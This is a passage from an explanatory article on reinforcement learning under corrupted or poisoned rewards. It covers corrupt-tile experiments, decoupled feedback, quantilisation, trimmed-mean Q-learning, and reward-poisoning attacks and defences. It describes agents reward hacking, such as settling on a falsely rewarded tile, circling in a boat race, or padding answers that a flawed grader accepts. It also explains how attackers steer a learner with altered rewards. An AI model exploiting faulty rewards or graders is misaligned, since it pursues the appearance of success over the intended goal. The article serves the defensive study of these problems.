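The same assumption can also help locate errors. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) shows that an agent can learn the best policy if the corruption is sufficiently "spiky", meaning that corrupt rewards differ sharply from those of nearby states. The paper's algorithm found the corrupt states in two simple grid environments. But a true reward can also change sharply between nearby states, as it does at the edge of the table.

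The share of wrong readings a method can tolerate depends on how it combines the readings. Suppose the true reward is 1, but 30 percent of readings are 0 and another 30 percent are −1. The mean is 0.1 and the median is 0, but the most common value is 1, the true reward. Correct readings make up 40 percent of the total, less than half but more than either wrong value. Inverting the error rates can handle even more errors if the rates are known.

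Error rates measured under one policy may be wrong for the next. In the padding example, the grader accepts 30 percent of wrong answers when the model pads half its answers. If the model learns to pad 90 percent of its answers, 58 of every 100 answers are wrong and the grader accepts 27 of them, or 47 percent. Everitt and colleagues leave open the harder case where the agent's actions change the errors themselves, for instance by building a "delusion box" around the agent that controls what it observes.

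The number of visits to a situation matters because with only one reading, there is nothing to compare it with. A neural network can use readings from similar situations instead, but it then relies more on those situations having similar rewards.

When the true reward changes, the median of all past readings can be slow to reflect it. If an action earned 1 on its first 1,000 visits and 0 from then on, the median stays at 1 for another 1,000 visits. If the program keeps only the latest 200 readings, the median changes after about 100 visits, but a fault that lasts just over 100 visits would also change it.

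### A region that always pays a wrong reward

A reward error is hardest to detect when it occurs every time in the same place. Everitt and colleagues demonstrate the damage in a grid of 25 tiles. A goal tile has a true reward of 0.9, and a corrupt tile has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Every empty tile gives a reward of 0.1, and the agent can stay on any tile indefinitely. After a million steps, a Q-learning agent had spent nearly all of its time on the corrupt tile, with an average observed reward of 0.923 and an average true reward of 0.0085.

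They did not test a reward estimator, but we can work out what one would do. Suppose it has trained on the empty tiles and predicts 0.1 everywhere. Each visit moves its prediction for that tile a tenth of the way to the observed reward, and the filter's threshold is 0.5. The corrupt tile's reward of 1 gives a residual of 0.9 on the first visit. The residual shrinks by a tenth with each visit, to 0.53 on the sixth and 0.48 on the seventh, when the reward passes the filter. The goal tile's reward of 0.9 starts with a residual of 0.8 and passes on the sixth visit. The filter therefore delays the true reward almost as long as the false one, and the agent then prefers the corrupt tile because its reward is higher.

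Keeping flagged rewards out of the estimator's training data would block the corrupt tile for good, but it would block the goal as well.

The other methods fail for the same reason:

- Replacement gives the agent the estimator's prediction, which approaches 1 on the corrupt tile.
- Reweighting by predicted variance gives the false reward full weight, because it never varies.
- Majority voting takes 1 as the true reward, since every reading agrees.
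- Several estimators trained on the same readings all learn to predict 1, so they don't disagree.

More data makes each of these errors more certain. An estimator trained in advance on a version of the grid without the false reward would keep flagging that reward, as in the box-pushing tests of Opryshko and colleagues. But this requires information from outside the observed rewards, namely a trustworthy version of the environment.

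### Learning about a state from elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues trace the problem to what they call self-observation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it gets no evidence against a falsely high reward in a corrupt state. They propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent also learn a state's reward while in a different state.

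In one example with two states, each reward is either 0 or 1, and at most one state corrupts the agent's observations. With ordinary feedback, the agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true rewards could then be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, since one observation may be wrong. With decoupled feedback, the agent receives information about both rewards in each state. If it observes 0 and 1 in both states, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

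Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. The second condition works by majority vote. If two states may be corrupt, observations from five states include at least three correct ones, which all agree. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent can observe each state's reward from only one state, so these conditions are met only when there is no corruption.

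The proof shows that learning is possible but does not guarantee that it is fast. For a grid of 25 tiles with five actions, the upper bound on the expected number of steps is about 8 × 10¹⁶.

A reward estimator can predict the shower's reward from readings in the kitchen and the hallway, but this prediction is a guess based on similarity, not decoupled feedback. It would be just as low for a room that really did deserve a high reward. Once the estimator trains on readings from the shower itself, its evidence comes from the corrupt state again.

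The training data can provide separate evidence that the network lacks. For example, a person in a safe laboratory could score recordings of the robot in the shower, and an estimator could be trained on those scores. Everitt and colleagues consider careful human evaluations like these, and stories that describe the value of many situations, realistic ways to meet their conditions. Watching a human supervisor act is less reliable, because the supervisor's choices mostly show the value of states close to the current one.

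Even this works only when the error depends on where the agent is, as with the shower's effect on the sensor. A grader that overrates padded answers does so regardless of where the agent is. Asking the same grader many times, or several graders with the same weakness, produces a clear majority for the wrong answer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken human evaluations probably need different assumptions from those they make for faulty sensors.

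### Settling for a good reward instead of the highest

If no outside evidence exists, an agent can reduce the damage by optimising less aggressively. Everitt and colleagues tested an approach called quantilisation, in which the agent explores every state, lists those with an observed reward above some threshold, picks one at random and stays there. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, the agent will probably pick a good one. Quantilisation uses no reward estimator and changes no rewards.

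The table shows the average true reward per step over 100 runs. The third column gives the range over three thresholds, and the last is a simple calculation that assumes the agent spends all its time on a randomly chosen high-reward tile:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilisation | Expected from a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.05–0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.60 |
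| 4 | 0.009 | 0.67–0.77 | 0.72 |

A random choice is right four times in five when there are four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, but only half the time when there is a single goal tile. The measured rewards in the single-goal case were even lower.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt and high rewards are common enough, average regret is at most 0.06 per step. They suggest the method might help in the boat race, where circling scored only about 20 percent more than winning. An agent that accepted a slightly lower score could choose from many ways of winning. But the general version is impractical because it has to estimate the value of every possible policy.

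### A guarantee when fewer than half of the rewards are wrong

A much stronger guarantee is possible when the errors occur at random times. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, assume that each reward is corrupted with a fixed probability ε below one half. The false reward can be any size and depend on the state, the action and everything that happened before. The true rewards can also be random, as long as their variance is finite.

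At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the observed reward to a list for the current state and action.
2. It splits the list in two and uses one half to calculate upper and lower cutoffs.
3. It averages the rewards in the other half that fall between the cutoffs.
4. If the size of this average exceeds a limit, it uses 0 instead.
5. It gives the result to an ordinary Q-learning update in place of the observed reward.

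This is a replacement method. It leaves extreme rewards out of the average, but the agent still updates its values at every step. Step 4 limits the estimate, not individual rewards, because a trimmed mean is occasionally far off, particularly when the list is short.

The limit is 0 during an initial period, so the agent treats every reward as 0 until it has collected enough data. Suppose there are 100 states with four actions each, a run lasts 10 million steps, and the guarantee must hold with 95 percent probability. If all 400 state-action pairs are equally common, the initial period lasts about 620,000 steps. If the rarest pair occurs once in 100,000 steps, the period lasts about 155 million steps, which is longer than the run. After the initial period, the limit gradually tightens, but with high probability the estimates never reach it.

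Maity and Mitra bound the largest error in any of the learned Q-values. One part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, as it does for Q-learning without corruption. The other part does not shrink with more data:

c × σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ))

Here c is an unspecified constant, σ is an upper limit on the size of the average reward and on its standard deviation, λ is the share of steps spent on the rarest pair, and γ is the discount factor. This bound does not depend on the size of the false rewards, so an attacker cannot increase it by reporting −2,000 instead of −20. Reducing the share of corrupted rewards to a quarter of its original value halves this part of the error.

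In practice, the bound can be too loose to be useful. With σ at about 1, ε at 0.01, λ at 1/400 and γ at 0.99, the bound is about 4,000c. If average rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, no Q-value can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if c is very small.

Some lasting error is unavoidable when true rewards are random. Suppose an action's observed reward is 10 one time in a hundred and otherwise 0. The true reward might always be 0, with an attacker adding the 10s. Or the 10s might be correct, with the attacker imitating ordinary rewards. The average true reward is 0 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, and no amount of data can distinguish the two. At a discount factor of 0.99, a gap of 0.1 at every step adds up to 10 in discounted reward.

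Maity and Mitra prove that for every algorithm there are cases where, with probability at least 1/4, the error is at least a constant times σ√ε/(1 − γ). This lower bound matches their upper bound except for λ, which accounts for a factor of 400 in the example. They prove the lower bound for an easier setting, in which the agent observes every pair at every step.

The lasting error disappears when the true reward is fixed for each state and action. Once the agent has enough readings, more than half of them equal the true reward, so the median does too.

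The guarantee does not cover the corrupt tile, because the proof requires the chance of corruption to stay below one half for each state and action, and the tile's reward is wrong on every visit. An attacker who can send any reward value at random moments is therefore easier to defend against than a small error that always occurs in the same place.

### What carries over to neural networks

The proof applies to a finite table of states and actions, and Maity and Mitra leave neural networks and other function approximators to future work. In their tests on small problems, including grid worlds and a simple taxi game, standard Q-learning made large errors, while their versions came close to the optimal values.

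A network pools readings from similar situations instead of keeping a separate list for each one, so it can combine readings with different error rates. If a corridor's sensor fails 60 percent of the time, readings from the next room may correct the prediction for the corridor, or the corridor's errors may distort the predictions for the room.

The data requirements are also hard to meet. The algorithm must visit every state-action pair, store every reward and be given an upper bound on ε. Successive steps in a real run are correlated, and the version with a guarantee for this case uses only one in every τ steps, where τ depends on how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

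A program could easily copy some parts of the design, such as training its estimator with absolute error, limiting the size of the predictions, and waiting until the estimator has enough data before using it. These precautions seem sensible, but copying them does not provide the mathematical guarantee.

### When an environment resists poisoning

An attacker who wants the agent to learn a particular policy can often succeed with little total change to the rewards. The attacker leaves rewards unchanged when the agent follows that policy and lowers them when it deviates. As the agent learns, it deviates less often, so the attacker needs to change fewer rewards.

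*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies when this strategy fails in linear environments, where the reward and the probability of each next state are both weighted sums of known features of the state and action. The attacker looks for new reward weights that leave the rewards along the desired policy unchanged but make each of its actions better than every alternative by some margin. If such weights exist, the total amount of tampering needed grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If they do not, the attacker must keep tampering at a steady rate for as long as training continues.

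For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.4 for each box it carries, and an attacker wants it to carry one box instead of two. The attacker must leave the reward for one box at 0.4, so a learner that fits a single weight per box predicts 0.8 for two. The attacker can report 0 whenever the robot carries two boxes, but the many correct rewards for one box keep moving the estimate back towards 0.4 per box. The robot then tries two boxes again, and the attacker has to corrupt the reward again.

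A learner that stores a separate value for each action has no such protection. It records 0 for carrying two boxes and rarely tries it again. Resistance therefore depends on both the environment and how the learner represents it.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also approximated more complex environments with learned linear features. Environments that their test classified as resistant were markedly harder to poison than those it classified as vulnerable. The researchers caution that the guarantee may not hold for the original, non-linear environments. The test also covers only one target policy at a time, so an environment that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another.

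### Defences against a deliberate attacker

A residual filter works poorly against an attacker who changes rewards consistently. Suppose an agent chooses between left, with a true reward of 1, and right, with a true reward of 0.5. An attacker wants the agent to go right, and needs right to look better by 0.1. The smallest such change, measured by the sum of squares, lowers the reward for left to 0.7 and raises the reward for right to 0.8. The agent always receives these altered rewards, so an estimator learns them exactly and every residual is zero.

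*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* exploits the fact that this attacker makes the smallest possible change. If the agent knows the margin of 0.1, a gap of exactly that size is suspicious. The true rewards could be 0.7 + a for left and 0.8 − a for right, where a is zero or any positive number. If the agent goes left with probability p, its average true reward is:

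0.8 − 0.1p + a(2p − 1)

If p is below 0.5, this reward becomes arbitrarily low as a grows. The defence maximises the worst-case reward, so it chooses p = 0.5, which guarantees an average of 0.75. An undefended agent would always go right and earn 0.5. Because the rewards may be poisoned, the defence changes how the agent chooses its policy, but it doesn't replace or discard any rewards.

If the agent does not know the margin, it can use an upper limit instead. The defence still depends on the attacker behaving as expected, and in some environments the agent can do worse with the defence than it would by following the attacker's own policy.

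Another approach is to train an agent against many attackers in advance. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of network used in language models. The transformer chooses each action based on a record of its recent actions and rewards, so it can adapt to a new task without changing its weights. False rewards in the record can still mislead it.

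During training, each task has its own attacker, which corrupts a fraction of the rewards and learns to minimize the agent's true return. The agent meanwhile learns to use the corrupted record to choose the best action. It does not explicitly discard, replace or reweight any reward, although it may learn to do something similar internally.

Sasnauskas and colleagues compared this agent with standard algorithms and with others designed to withstand corrupted rewards. Their main tests used bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several options with random rewards. The trained agent did significantly better than the other algorithms against learned attackers. They report that it was also robust against attackers that adapt to its behaviour and in tasks with more than one state.

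The trained agent had an advantage in this comparison because it had practised on similar tasks and attackers. Training also required uncorrupted environments and knowing the best action for each situation, which the designer of a real system may not have. The results don't show how the agent would cope with a kind of attack it had never encountered.
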